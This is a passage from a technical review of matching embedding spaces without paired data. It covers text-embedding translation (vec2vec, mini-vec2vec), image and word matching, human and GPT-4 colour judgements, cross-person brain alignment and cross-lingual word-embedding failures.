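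The matching score alone may not identify the good run. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, found that the score maximised by one common method can be high even when the matches are wrong. They detected failures on a set of images and captions by checking a map against maps fitted separately between other models. But this check requires embeddings of the same items from several models on each side, and someone with a leaked database usually has vectors from only one unknown model.

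### Matching clusters instead of passages

Dar's mini-vec2vec drops the adversarial training. It relies on topics, which are likely to recur in both collections even if no passage does:

1. Subtract each side's average vector and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Sort each side's vectors into 20 clusters with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of 20 centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.
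3. Match the two sets of centres by their similarities to one another. This is a quadratic assignment problem, but with only 20 items. Dar runs a local search 30 times and keeps the best matching.
4. Describe each passage by its similarities to the 20 matched centres.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 to get 30 such descriptions, and join them into a list of 600 numbers per passage.
6. For each source passage, find the 50 target passages with the most similar lists, and average their vectors. Use these averages as the source passages' partners and fit a rotation with the Procrustes formula.
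7. Refine the rotation.

The lists in steps 4 and 5 are relative representations, which Luca Moschella and colleagues proposed in 2022. Each describes a point by how close it is to a set of landmarks, so points can be compared across spaces with different coordinates. The original version needed known pairs as landmarks, but Dar uses matched cluster centres instead.

Suppose three of the centres represent sport, medicine and cookery. One model gives a football report similarities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to them. The other model gives a different football report 0.65, 0.15 and 0.2, and a recipe 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The two football reports match closely. But if step 3 had swapped the sport and cookery centres, the recipe's list would be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, making it the better match. Joining 30 descriptions reduces the effect of such mistakes, provided the runs don't all make the same one.

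Refinement has two stages. The first maps a sample of 10,000 source vectors into the target space, averages the 50 target vectors nearest to each, fits a new rotation to these averages, and moves the map halfway towards it. Dar averages many neighbours because no target passage is an exact counterpart of the source passage. The second stage sorts the source vectors into 500 clusters and maps their centres into the target space. K-means then adjusts the mapped centres to fit the target vectors, which gives 500 new pairs. One round of this second stage helped, but more rounds made the map slightly worse.

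Dar used about 26,000 passages per side, also from Natural Questions. Top-1 accuracy among 8,192 candidates was between 0.96 and 1.00 in all 20 directions. Accuracy was more than 0.01 below vec2vec's published result in only one direction, Stella to GTR (0.96 against 1.00). From E5 to GTR, it was 0.96, against 0.82 for vec2vec. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics card. Dar's figures are averages of three runs with almost no variation, whereas vec2vec's come from the best of several starts.

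For one pair of models, GTR and GTE, the method often settled on a worse map. Dar used 30 clusters instead of 20 for this pair, which made these failures rarer but didn't eliminate them. Even the worse maps were about 90% accurate. Without paired data, though, it would be hard to notice that these models needed a different setting.

### Independent reruns

Schnaus and colleagues reran both methods on ten pairs made from the same five models, with 250,000 passages from Natural Questions on each side. They averaged over five random starts rather than selecting the best, which they consider impossible without paired data. Mini-vec2vec still performed well, with only 0.03% of the wrong candidates closer than the right one, or about two of 8,191. With vec2vec, 41% were closer, or about 3,350, which is not much better than chance. Jha and colleagues had reported average ranks of about 5 or better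 for vec2vec on the same kind of text.

Unstable training explains part of this gap, but probably not all of it. Three of the ten pairs consist of two BERT models, which should be easy to translate between. If one run in five succeeded on the other seven pairs and the other runs did no better than chance, the average would be about 28%. The smaller collections or differences in training probably also contributed. The rerun shows that someone following the method may not get a working map, though it doesn't show that the published vec2vec maps were wrong.

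Schnaus and colleagues' own method also starts from matched cluster centres, as Dar's does, but uses a stronger solver for the quadratic assignment problem. The share of wrong candidates closer than the right one rounded to 0.0000. The solver accounted for the improvement on GTR and GTE, the pair Dar's method had trouble with. Before any refinement, Dar's local search left 7–8% of the wrong candidates closer than the right one, while the stronger solver left almost none. The two spaces evidently shared enough structure to determine the match, but Dar's search failed to find it.

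### What the rotation shows

Since mini-vec2vec's map is close to a rotation, its success suggests that the models' spaces are roughly rotations of each other. But the average cosine between a mapped vector and its target was only 0.49 to 0.71 after the common component was removed. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Unrelated passages are usually close to 90 degrees apart, so this is enough to pick out one passage among thousands, but it leaves a lot of each vector unexplained.

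Allowing stretching and shearing as well as rotation might not improve the fit much. *DuoJEPA* (2026) compared two separately trained spaces of different modalities and found that an unrestricted linear map fit at most marginally better than a rotation.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) offers some theory about when to expect a rotation. It studies models that learn from pairs of inputs treated as two views of the same thing. For one such training objective, it proves that separately trained models learn the same representation up to a rotation if their inputs depict the same world and their pairs relate the same states of it. The theorem doesn't directly cover the five text models, but they were trained in a similar way. E5 and GTE, for example, both learned by moving the embeddings of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts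 further apart.

The experiments support the strong hypothesis under favourable conditions. All five models learned from ordinary human writing with broadly similar objectives, and the experiments matched each pair on two samples from the same source. The models' shared structure could come from their similar training, and the experiments don't show that any two capable models would have it.

The structure may also reflect surface features such as vocabulary and style, which would help a solver just as much as meaning does. A harder test would pair a model trained only on English with one trained only on Chinese, using separate texts in each language, so that shared vocabulary couldn't help.

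## Matching words with images and brain activity

Photographs have no vocabulary or writing style to help a solver. If a solver matches pictures of cats to the word "cat" using only similarities among the pictures and among the words, it must be relying on something else, such as which things look alike or tend to appear together. Researchers have tried this with image and language models, and have also tried to match people's colour judgements and brain responses.

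### Whether the right match stands out

A two-year-old typically knows 200 to 300 words, most of which nobody has explicitly taught. In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) asked whether a child could in principle learn names by aligning what they see with what they hear.

They built one set of vectors from text using GloVe, which learns word vectors from counts of how often words occur near each other. They also applied GloVe to the labels of about nine million photographs, counting how often two things appear in the same picture, and to the labels of about two million ten-second sound clips.

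Roads and Love scored each matching by the rank correlation between the two tables of similarities. They already knew the right matching, so instead of searching for the best one, they sampled up to 10,000 matchings at each level of accuracy and checked whether the more accurate ones scored higher.

For text and images, the correlation between a matching's score and its accuracy rose with the number of concepts, from 0.16 with 10 concepts to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. Each added concept gives every other concept one more similarity that can distinguish it from the rest. With few concepts, many wrong matchings score higher than the right one. Roads and Love measured this on a scale from 0, where every wrong matching scores higher, to 1, where none does. Adding sound as a third system raised the value on this scale from 0.50 to 0.61 for 10 concepts, but only from 0.945 to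 0.954 for 59.

Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as pear and apple, lowered the score by an average of 0.16%, compared with 1.31% for concepts from different groups, such as pear and violin. A solver that maximises this score will therefore match groups correctly much more easily than the individual concepts within them, and a little noise could hide the difference between pear and apple.

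The words that children learn earliest were easier to align than random words (0.65 against 0.53 for the smallest sets). This fits the idea that children align what they see with what they hear, but Roads and Love did not test children, and adults may simply favour these words when talking to children. The photographs' labels had also divided each scene into human concepts, but Roads and Love still found fairly strong alignment when they replaced the labels with features from a network trained on unlabelled images.

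### Ten kinds of picture and ten names

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, did search for the match. (Schnaus also led the 2026 work on text-embedding models.) They averaged a vision model's vectors for all the images in a class to get one vector xᵢ per class. They did the same with a language model's vectors for several phrases naming each class, which gave the vectors yᵢ. They then looked for the matching π that minimises

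Σ (|xᵢ − xⱼ| − |y_π(i) − y_π(j)|)²

This is the quadratic assignment problem from the four-item example, with distances instead of similarities. Averaging requires knowing which images belong to the same class, but not what the class is called.

The first tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and CINIC-10, which has the same classes but different pictures. With only ten classes, the researchers could test every matching. Of 32 vision models, the DINOv2 family did best, reaching 80% on CIFAR-10 with one language model and 100% on CINIC-10 with another. DINOv2 was trained on images alone, so captions could not have helped it.

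Six of the classes are animals and four are vehicles. A solver that only separated animals from vehicles and matched classes at random within each group would average 20% accuracy, and would get eight or more classes right about once in 800 attempts. An accuracy of 80% is therefore good evidence that the two models share finer structure than the distinction between animals and vehicles.

However, the result depends heavily on the choice of models. The table shows how accurate the best-fitting matching was for the largest DINOv2 model, CLIP (trained on captioned images) and DeiT (trained on labelled photographs). The two language models are MPNet and RoBERTa.

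| Vision model | CIFAR-10, MPNet | CIFAR-10, RoBERTa | CINIC-10, MPNet | CINIC-10, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 69.5% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| CLIP | 20.5% | 47% | 50% | 80% |
| DeiT | 28.5% | 59% | 10% | 40% |

The average is 57%. A better search wouldn't improve these figures, because no other matching fits better. For DeiT and MPNet on CINIC-10, the best-fitting matching got one class in ten right, while a cruder method found matchings that fitted slightly worse but averaged 68% correct. Someone without the correct answers would have had good reason to choose the less accurate matching, because it fitted better.

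### How a solver can prove that it has finished

Testing every matching becomes impractical well before 20 classes, so Schnaus and colleagues adapted the Hahn-Grant solver, which computes a lower bound on the error to check whether its matching is the best possible.

The four-item example from earlier shows the idea. Suppose we pair a with y. Then b, c and d must go to w, z and x in some order, and a's similarities will disagree with y's by some minimum amount whichever order we choose. The cheapest order is b–w, c–z, d–x, with three squared differences of 0.0025, so pairing a with y costs at least 0.0075. (This equals the squared distance between the sorted signatures of a and y, because sorting two lists is the cheapest way to pair their entries.)

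Doing the same for all 16 possible pairs gives a table of minimum disagreements. The one-to-one assignment with the smallest total is a–y (0.0075), b–w (0.005), c–z (0.005) and d–x (0.0025), which adds up to 0.02. This total counts each disagreement twice, once from each end, so no matching can have an error below 0.01. The matching we found earlier has an error of exactly 0.01, so we know it is the best without testing the other 23.

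On harder problems, this first bound is usually too low. The minimum cost of a–y might assume that b goes to w, while the minimum cost of c–z assumes that b goes to x. The Hahn-Grant solver raises the bound by moving costs around:

1. For every possible pair, it solves a small assignment problem and moves the unavoidable cost into the table.
2. It solves the assignment problem for the table itself and moves the unavoidable cost into a running total.
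3. It spreads whatever is left in the table back over the original disagreements and repeats the process.

The disagreement between ab and yw can count towards either a–y or b–w, and repeating the steps lets the solver assign it to whichever one raises the bound. The remaining disagreements never become negative, so the running total is always a valid lower bound. Schnaus and colleagues reduced the memory the solver needs, started it from the best of 100 runs of simpler methods, and checked every assignment it produced along the way as a possible answer.

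Simpler solvers often did badly. For DINOv2 and RoBERTa on CIFAR-10, where the best matching is completely correct, LocalCKA averaged 18.5% accuracy, Gromov-Wasserstein matching with an entropy bonus 33.5%, and FAQ, a common relaxation method, 38.0%. The adapted Hahn-Grant solver and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, both found the best matching every time.

For N classes, each round solves about N² assignment problems, and each problem takes up to about N³ steps, so the work grows as N⁵. Going from 10 classes to 100 multiplies it by 100,000. In tests on CIFAR-100, the solver proved its answers optimal for up to 40 classes. With all 100 classes, a large gap remained between the bound and the best matching it had found.

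### Larger sets and the choice of classes

For each size in the larger tests, Schnaus and colleagues used the correct match to find the ten subsets of classes on which the vision and language models agreed best, rather than picking classes at random. They then tested whether the solver could match those subsets. Many subsets with fewer than 40 classes gave accurate matches, but accuracy fell as the number of classes grew. CLIP did best at most sizes, probably because its training on captions had already brought its image similarities closer to those of language.

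This shows that some sets of classes can be matched, but not that someone without the correct match could find those sets. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 classes out of 100, so a search through them would find some apparent agreement even between unrelated tables. A useful control would choose subsets in the same way after shuffling one model's classes, but the paper doesn't report one. Schnaus and colleagues also found that adding dictionary definitions to the class names improved performance on one of the two collections, but someone without an answer key couldn't have checked whether it helped.

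They also tried matching without labelled classes. They sorted the CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters, matched the cluster centres to the ten class names, and gave every image the name of its cluster. With DINOv2 and RoBERTa, 51.1% of the images got the right name, compared with 10% by chance. Other combinations of models scored between 26.8% and 45.4%.

Most of the errors came from the matching. With DeiT and RoBERTa, the correct matching of clusters to names would have labelled 84.6% of the images correctly, but the solver's matching labelled only 45.4% correctly. The clusters contained some images from the wrong classes, which shifted the cluster centres and changed the distances between them. The method also has to be given the list of names and the number of clusters.

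### What an untrained network shares with language

To justify their approach, Schnaus and colleagues shuffled a growing share of correctly paired images and captions. Agreement between the vision and language models fell steadily, which suggested that it is unusually high for the correct pairing.

An appendix shows the same steady fall for networks with random weights and for raw pixel values, although their agreement started lower. Pictures of farm animals, for example, often have green backgrounds, so even their raw pixel values are similar. An untrained network roughly preserves the distances between images, so it keeps these similarities.

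The steady fall therefore doesn't show that a vision model has learned anything about meaning. It only requires the two tables to be somewhat correlated, which may not be enough for the correct matching to score better than every other. The appendix also doesn't show that untrained networks can be matched to language, because its experiments only shuffle known pairs and never search for a matching. Running the solver on untrained networks and raw pixels would show how much of DINOv2's success depends on its training.

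### Why colours are easier to match

Two people might agree on what to call "red" but have different experiences when they see it. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) approached this question by comparing people's judgements of how similar colours are. If one person's red were another's blue, the two might also disagree about which other colours red resembles. The researchers aligned the similarity judgements of colour-neurotypical people across 93 colours without using the colours' identities. A workshop version of the paper reports that colour-blind people's judgements could not be aligned with those of colour-neurotypical people.

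Colour suits this method because the similarities between colours are uneven. Four hues evenly spaced around a circle would have the same eight symmetries as the ring of four acquaintances. If the gaps were instead 70, 80, 100 and 110 degrees, all six distances would differ and only one matching would fit. Real colours also differ in lightness and strength, which helps further. As IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* points out, green is more similar to turquoise than to red, and red is more similar to pink than to yellow. A different matching of colours would usually break relations like these.

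In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2024), Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compared how people and language models judge the similarity of colours. A group of 426 colour-neurotypical people had rated pairs of colours from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). The researchers averaged these ratings and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs, giving each colour as a six-digit code. For comparison, they calculated the distances between colours in RGB, which describes colours by their red, green and blue components, and in LAB, which colour scientists designed to approximate perceived differences.

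The table compares each of these with the human ratings. Chance is about 1.1%.

| Source of similarities | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

LAB's correlation was almost as high as GPT-4's, but it matched only four colours, while GPT-4 matched 85. LAB also did worse than GPT-3.5, whose correlation was lower. Many of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were close to the right colour, but LAB's were not, so LAB's matching probably got even the broad arrangement of colours wrong. A correlation calculated with known pairs is therefore a poor guide to whether a solver could find those pairs.

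The researchers ran the optimisation 500 times and kept the matching with the lowest Gromov-Wasserstein distance, a rule that doesn't require knowing the correct pairs. Averaging over hundreds of people removes much of the variation between individuals, so the 91.4% result doesn't show that GPT-4 matches any particular person. GPT-4 was also trained on a great deal of human writing about colour, and its ratings may reproduce what people say. The match therefore doesn't show that it developed a similar structure independently.

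Other kinds of perception can be harder to match. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* applied the same method to visual judgements and verbal descriptions of materials. The judgements and descriptions aligned by broad category, but not item by item. An earlier version of *Is my 'red' your 'red'?* reported alignment between people for 1,854 natural objects, so a large number of items doesn't necessarily prevent alignment.

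IAI disputes the conclusion that people whose similarity ratings align share the same experience of colour. Two people could experience every colour differently but find the same colours similar to the same degree. Their ratings would be identical, so alignment could not tell them apart. The method can only rule out differences in experience that change how similar the colours seem.

### From one brain to another

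Researchers who compare brains with language models usually rely on paired data. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 such comparisons and found that 22 gave people and models the same material and fitted a map between the brain and model responses. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, instead tried to translate brain activity between people who had seen different images.

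The researchers used brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. Each person saw up to 10,000 images, up to three times each. The researchers trained only on images that no two people shared, and tested on 515 images that all eight had seen.

The repeats are essential because brain scans are noisy. When the researchers used the preprocessed responses directly, the response to one showing of an image picked out another showing of the same image, among 515, only 7% of the time. They therefore trained an encoder for each person:

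1. Give more weight to locations in the brain that respond consistently to repeats of the same image.
2. Reduce the roughly 85,000 measurements to 128 numbers, keeping the patterns that repeats have in common.
3. Train a small neural network to move responses to the same image closer together and responses to different images further apart.

This raised the figure from 7% to 82%. The encoder never uses pairs from different people, but it requires each person's responses to be grouped by image. That is a kind of supervision within each person, and scans without repeated images wouldn't provide it.

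Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used Dar's mini-vec2vec, which matches cluster centres and then fits a rotation, to translate between people. The result depended on the random start, so they computed ten rotations for each of the 56 ordered pairs of people and chose the most consistent combination. In a consistent combination, translating from person s to person t and then to person p should give nearly the same result as translating directly from s to p.

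This check doesn't need everyone to have seen the same items, unlike the one Yin and colleagues used on images and captions. It can still miss some mistakes. If every map to or from one person were wrong by the same half turn, the half turns would cancel out in each comparison and the maps would look perfectly consistent.

The chosen rotations identified the right test image 78% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. Combining them into a single rotation per person, which carries everyone's responses into a common space, raised this to 82%. A rotation fitted to as many as 485 shared images reached 88%, so the lack of paired data reduced accuracy relatively little. Gromov-Wasserstein matching reached only 46.5%, even though it worked directly on the 515 test images, where every item had a counterpart.

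The common space also helped predict brain activity. A decoder trained on one person's responses could predict that person's activity from someone else's translated responses, with an average correlation of 0.35 between predicted and measured activity. The correlation was 0.43 when the decoder used the person's own responses.

Some of the shared structure may come from the encoders, which had the same design and training objective for all eight people. The spaces also aren't identical, since the distances between images in two people's spaces had an average correlation of 0.63. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues say that showing approximate isometry would require more direct tests. They haven't shown that the method works with noisier scans or with tasks other than looking at photographs.

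Brain responses resembled the representations in artificial models less than they resembled those of other people. Even when fitted with the correct pairs, an orthogonal (rotation-like) map from a vision model to a person's brain responses identified at most 29% of the test images, compared with 51% for a more flexible linear map. An orthogonal map may therefore be a poor choice for matching a person with a model, even though it works between two people.

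### Comparing the cases

| Case | Items to match | Overlap between the sides | Accuracy | Help from selection or labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classes and names | 10 | Complete | 10–100% | Labels group the images into classes |
| Image clusters and names | 10 | Same classes, imperfect clusters | 27–51% of images | The number of clusters and the names are known |
| Human colour ratings and GPT-4's | 93 | Complete | 91% | Averages over a group, best of 500 runs by matching score |
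| Two people's brain responses | 515 test images | No shared training images | 78–82% | Repeated images, rotations chosen for consistency |

The 93 colours gave a better match than most sets of ten image classes, which fits the finding from Roads and Love that having more concepts makes the right matching easier to tell from wrong ones. But more items make the search harder, and nobody proved that the colour matching was the best possible. The brain study kept the search small by matching only cluster centres. It could then use thousands of images per person to fit the rotation.

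The studies also differ in how the two sets being matched overlap. In the image and colour studies, every item had exactly one counterpart in the other set, and the solvers assumed this. The brain study didn't require the same images in both sets, but all eight people looked at everyday photographs from the same collection, so most images probably had a similar one in the other set.

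## When the two sides are about different things

In most of the successful matches so far, both sides were about similar things. Wikipedia editions in different languages share many subjects, and both samples in the text-embedding experiments came from one collection. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups tested unsupervised methods without this advantage, using texts about different subjects (domain mismatch), distant languages, and vectors from different training algorithms. In these tests, accuracy often fell to zero.

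These results are now of only historical interest for translation, because language models learn to translate largely from bilingual text. They still matter to anyone who has to match two spaces without paired data.

Accuracy can be zero because the spaces share too little structure for any map to work, or because a good map exists and the solver didn't find it. The researchers could often tell which by fitting a map with known pairs. If that map was accurate, the problem was the search.

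### Parliament, encyclopedia and medicine

Søgaard and colleagues trained word vectors on proceedings of the European Parliament, on Wikipedia and on medical documents. They matched English with Spanish, Finnish and Hungarian in every combination of these texts. They cut each collection to 1.1 million sentences so that size couldn't explain the differences. They compared Conneau and colleagues' adversarial method with Procrustes refinement that started from identically spelled words.

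The table gives precision at 1 as a percentage. Each mixed combination has two versions, such as English parliament with Spanish Wikipedia and the reverse, and the table gives the higher score.

| Texts | Spanish, unsupervised | Spanish, identical words | Finnish, unsupervised | Finnish, identical words | Hungarian, unsupervised | Hungarian, identical words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parliament | 61.0 | 64.1 | 0.7 | 28.6 | 0.2 | 27.0 |
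| Both Wikipedia | 41.4 | 46.5 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 6.7 | 14.8 |
| Both medical | 49.4 | 49.2 | 1.0 | 8.1 | 0.5 | 15.6 |
| Parliament and Wikipedia | 0.1 | 25.5 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 9.2 |
| Parliament and medical | 0.0 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| Wikipedia and medical | 0.1 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 |

English and Spanish vectors trained on medical text matched about as well as the other same-subject pairs, so medical text isn't difficult in itself. The trouble came from pairing it with text on a different subject. Alignments with Finnish and Hungarian mostly failed even when the subjects matched, which Søgaard and colleagues attribute to the small amount of text.

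For Spanish, the identical words help separate the two explanations. They gave 25.5% for parliament and Wikipedia, so a usable map existed and the adversarial method failed to find it. They gave less than 10% when only one side was medical text, where the two sides probably no longer shared much of their structure. The theory would predict this result when two sets of concepts agree on few of their relations.

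Detecting a mismatch before starting would help. Søgaard and colleagues compared word frequencies across the texts, but they first needed a dictionary to translate the words. Someone who has both kinds of text in a single language can compare vocabularies directly. In *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?*, two halves of an English collection of United Nations documents shared 54.1% of their vocabulary, while UN documents and general web pages shared only 25.7%.

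### Mismatched texts in sentence translation

*When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* tested a complete translator that started from VecMap, software that combines similarity signatures with noisy refinement. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English. "UN" here means UN documents that are not translations of one another.

| Foreign text | English text | From Russian | From French |
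|---|---|---|---|
| UN | UN | 21.2 | 27.0 |
| Web | Web | 13.8 | 22.4 |
| News | News | 16.1 | 28.2 |
| UN | Web | 0.7 | 3.9 |

UN documents and web pages each worked well enough when they were on both sides, and the web-only systems did so with less than half as much text as the mismatched ones. Sinhala and Nepali, two languages for which unsupervised translation would actually be useful, scored 0.2 and 0.4. Both cases combined a distant language, poor text and a difference in subject.

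The French score of 3.9 was partly bad luck, because the first step of that run produced a dictionary with no correct words. When the researchers retrained everything, another run got 17.1% of the dictionary right and a final score of 17.4. Of ten attempts at the French dictionary, five got less than 0.1% right and the other five more than 15%. No attempt at the Russian dictionary got above 0.1%. The two spaces shared enough structure for a rough match in French, but whether a run found it depended on how the embeddings happened to turn out.

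Retraining the embeddings would probably reveal this failure even without an answer key, because the old and new dictionaries would have almost nothing in common. Rerunning only the solver is not enough, because VecMap gives nearly the same result each time on the same vectors.

Kim and colleagues tested a newer kind of system, a network pretrained on both languages. They always used news for the English text and varied the subject of the German or Russian text, with 20 million sentences in each language in every test.

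| German or Russian text | German to English | English to German | Russian to English | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 19.9 | 11.9 | 9.3 |
| Random web pages | 18.4 | 16.4 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| UN documents | 11.5 | 12.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

Web pages lowered scores less than UN documents did, perhaps because some web pages resemble news. At worst, the German scores fell by about half, whereas the VecMap system's French scores had fallen almost to zero. Pretraining may make a system less sensitive to mismatch, but the texts and languages also differed. Kim and colleagues' system also split both languages into word pieces from a shared list, and these pieces can act as anchors.

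Even two collections of news can differ too much for a system to learn to translate well without paired data. English-to-Chinese translation scored 15.1 when the training data was 1.7 million sentences of Chinese web news from 2008 to 2018 and the same amount of English web news from 2014 to 2017. It scored 1.9 when the Chinese text was instead 28.6 million sentences of agency news from 1995 to 2008. The period, publishers and style all changed, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

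Adding text is therefore a poor way to fix a mismatch in subject. Even when the German and English texts covered the same subjects, the result with a million sentences per side was within about two points of the result with 100 million.

Translated sentences helped far more than unpaired ones. For German, a system trained on 50,000 translated sentences plus unpaired text beat an unsupervised system trained on 100 million unpaired sentences. Without the unpaired text, 100,000 translated sentences were enough. For Russian, 20,000 translated sentences plus unpaired text matched the unsupervised system. The comparison favoured the unsupervised systems because their text came from the same domain as the test, while the translated sentences came from many domains.

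### Distant languages

Søgaard and colleagues also used full Wikipedia text, which kept the subject matter fairly constant, and varied the languages. The last column of the table gives the Laplacian eigenvalue difference, which is larger for less similar spaces.

| Languages | Unsupervised | Identical words | Eigenvalue difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.89% | 82.62% | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.83% | 52.63% | 2.56 |
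| English–Turkish | 32.71% | 39.22% | 3.14 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.06% | 46.56% | 3.27 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.62% | 24.35% | 3.98 |
| English–Greek | 0.07% | 42.96% | 5.01 |
| English–Estonian | 0.00% | 31.45% | 6.61 |
| English–Finnish | 0.09% | 28.01% | 7.33 |

A shortage of Finnish text doesn't explain the failure. Søgaard and colleagues tried again with 1.7 billion words of Finnish from the web, over a hundred times as much as Finnish Wikipedia supplied, and accuracy was still 0.0%.

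They suspected that grammar was the cause. Finnish and Estonian have more than ten grammatical cases, so one noun appears in many forms, each with its own vector. But Hungarian, which has as many cases, reached 45%, and Greek failed with only three. Estonian and Finnish also matched each other reasonably well. Success seems to depend on how much the two languages differ from each other, and no single grammatical feature explains the results.

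The search was at least partly responsible for the three failures, since using identical words gave accuracies between 28% and 43% for those pairs. Without identical words, about one run in ten succeeded. Reducing the vectors from 300 dimensions to 40 also made all three pairs succeed, with accuracies of 13.5% for Estonian, 15.3% for Finnish and 24.2% for Greek, but it lowered Spanish from 81.9% to 50.3%. If each run had a one-in-ten chance of success, all three would succeed by luck only once in a thousand tries. Søgaard and colleagues think larger vectors pick up rare peculiarities of each language that interfere with the matching.

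But distance also removes structure. Even with identical words as a starting point, Finnish reached only a third of the accuracy of Spanish.

### Predicting a failure from the two shapes

Søgaard and colleagues first tested whether small pieces of the two spaces matched exactly. They linked each of the ten most frequent English nouns to its nearest neighbours, did the same for their German translations, and found that the two graphs had different shapes. They also compared ten random samples of frequent English nouns with their Spanish translations, and the graphs matched in only one. The test is strict because a single different link counts as a failure, and English–Spanish translation works well despite these mismatches.

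The eigenvalue difference allows for degrees of similarity. Across the eight language pairs in the table, its correlation with accuracy was −0.89, so larger differences went with lower accuracy. All the pairs with a difference below 4 worked, and all those above 5 failed.

The 0.89 correlation comes from only eight pairs, however, and Søgaard and colleagues computed the differences on small groups of words and their dictionary translations. In principle, the measure doesn't need known translations. When Patra and colleagues computed it without a dictionary, from each language's most frequent words, its correlation with the adversarial method's accuracy was 0.61, even though they had picked the vocabulary size that gave the best correlation.

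More recent evidence also counts against the measure. *GRI* (Ali, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of a supervised method on Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil, and the version with the smallest eigenvalue difference was never the most accurate. The measure may still separate hopeless language pairs from easy ones, but it predicts small improvements poorly.

Patra and colleagues proposed a different measure, the Gromov-Hausdorff distance. It lays one space over the other as well as possible without stretching either, then reports the distance from the worst-placed point to its nearest neighbour on the other side. An exact calculation is impractical, so they computed a lower bound:

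1. Take the 5,000 most frequent words in each language and treat each word as its own cluster.
2. Link any two words closer together than a distance t, and raise t gradually from zero.
3. Record the values of t at which clusters merge.
4. Pair up the records of the two languages so that the largest disagreement between them is as small as possible. That disagreement gives the bound.

The lower bound on the distance between the two spaces was 0.17 for English and French, 0.44 for English and Russian, and 0.92 for English and Korean. The adversarial method's accuracy on these pairs was 82.3%, 44.0% and 5.1%. Across all the language pairs tested, the correlation between the bound and accuracy had a magnitude of 0.87, and calculating the bound required no dictionary. A low value is encouraging but not conclusive, because the true distance could be larger, and two spaces whose clusters merge at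 the same distances can still have several equally good matches.

Another warning sign is a learned map that is far from orthogonal. Patra and colleagues measured this with ‖I − WᵀW‖², which is 0 for a rotation. It was 0.01 for English and French but 54 for Russian and 106 for Hindi, and it predicted accuracy about as well as the Gromov-Hausdorff distance. Computing it requires no paired data, but it is informative only before Procrustes refinement, which makes every map orthogonal whether it is right or wrong.

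### One language, two algorithms

Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018), in *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, removed differences in language and subject matter as possible causes. They matched English with English, so each word's correct match was itself, using two separate samples of Wikipedia with more than 400 million words each. They trained vectors with five algorithms, including two versions of word2vec.

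When both sides used the same algorithm, the adversarial method matched between 99.2% and 99.7% of the test words. When the algorithms differed, it scored 0% for all ten combinations, even when both sides had trained on the same sample. Yet a Procrustes map fitted to 5,000 words with known matches scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, so an accurate map existed in every case.

Some algorithms spread the vectors evenly around the origin, while others pointed them in roughly the same direction. But centring the vectors and scaling them to equal length didn't help. Søgaard and colleagues also found that using a different context window or different lengths of word fragment on the Spanish side lowered the score by less than two points, as long as the algorithm stayed the same.

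Hartmann and colleagues suggest that different algorithms create so many local minima that the adversarial method can't escape them, though they leave this as an open question. This kind of failure is easy to see during training, even without known pairs. In successful runs, the discriminator's loss showed that the map was repeatedly making the two sides harder to tell apart. In failed runs, the loss dropped quickly and stayed low because the discriminator could still easily distinguish them.

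### The right group and the wrong word

Other failures are harder to notice. In Patra and colleagues' experiments, the adversarial method often chose a related word instead of the correct one, such as "grandmother" for *aunt*. Sentence translators make the same kind of mistake. Kim and colleagues' system that turned "four maps" into "eight things" also replaced Munich with "Austrailia" in the same headline, but it kept the year, 1856.

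Such a match can score well and recur across runs. One check is to swap similar items within a group and see how much the score changes. If swapping *aunt* and *grandmother* makes almost no difference, the data don't support either pairing, and it is more honest to report only that both words refer to relatives.

Patra and colleagues thought known pairs inside each group would fix the problem, and built a method that combines adversarial matching with a dictionary. The table compares this method with adversarial matching alone.

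| Known pairs | English to Russian | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial method) | 44.0% | 32.5% |
| 50 | 39.3% | 32.6% |
| 500 | 41.6% | 36.3% |
| 5,000 | 52.1% | 42.5% |

Fifty pairs added almost nothing for Chinese, and the Russian result was lower than with no pairs, though training was more stable. Refinement from the same 50 pairs without adversarial matching scored less than 1% in both languages. Getting from the right group to the right word took thousands of pairs, presumably because there are many groups and a pair in one gives little information about the others.

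### What better starting points fixed

Robust initialisation is the main reply to these results. *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* cites a 2019 comparison by Glavaš and colleagues, who counted a method as failing on a language pair if its average precision stayed below 0.05 in every run. The adversarial method failed on about 54% of the pairs, Gromov-Wasserstein matching on 46%, Hoshen and Wolf's method on 21% and VecMap on none.

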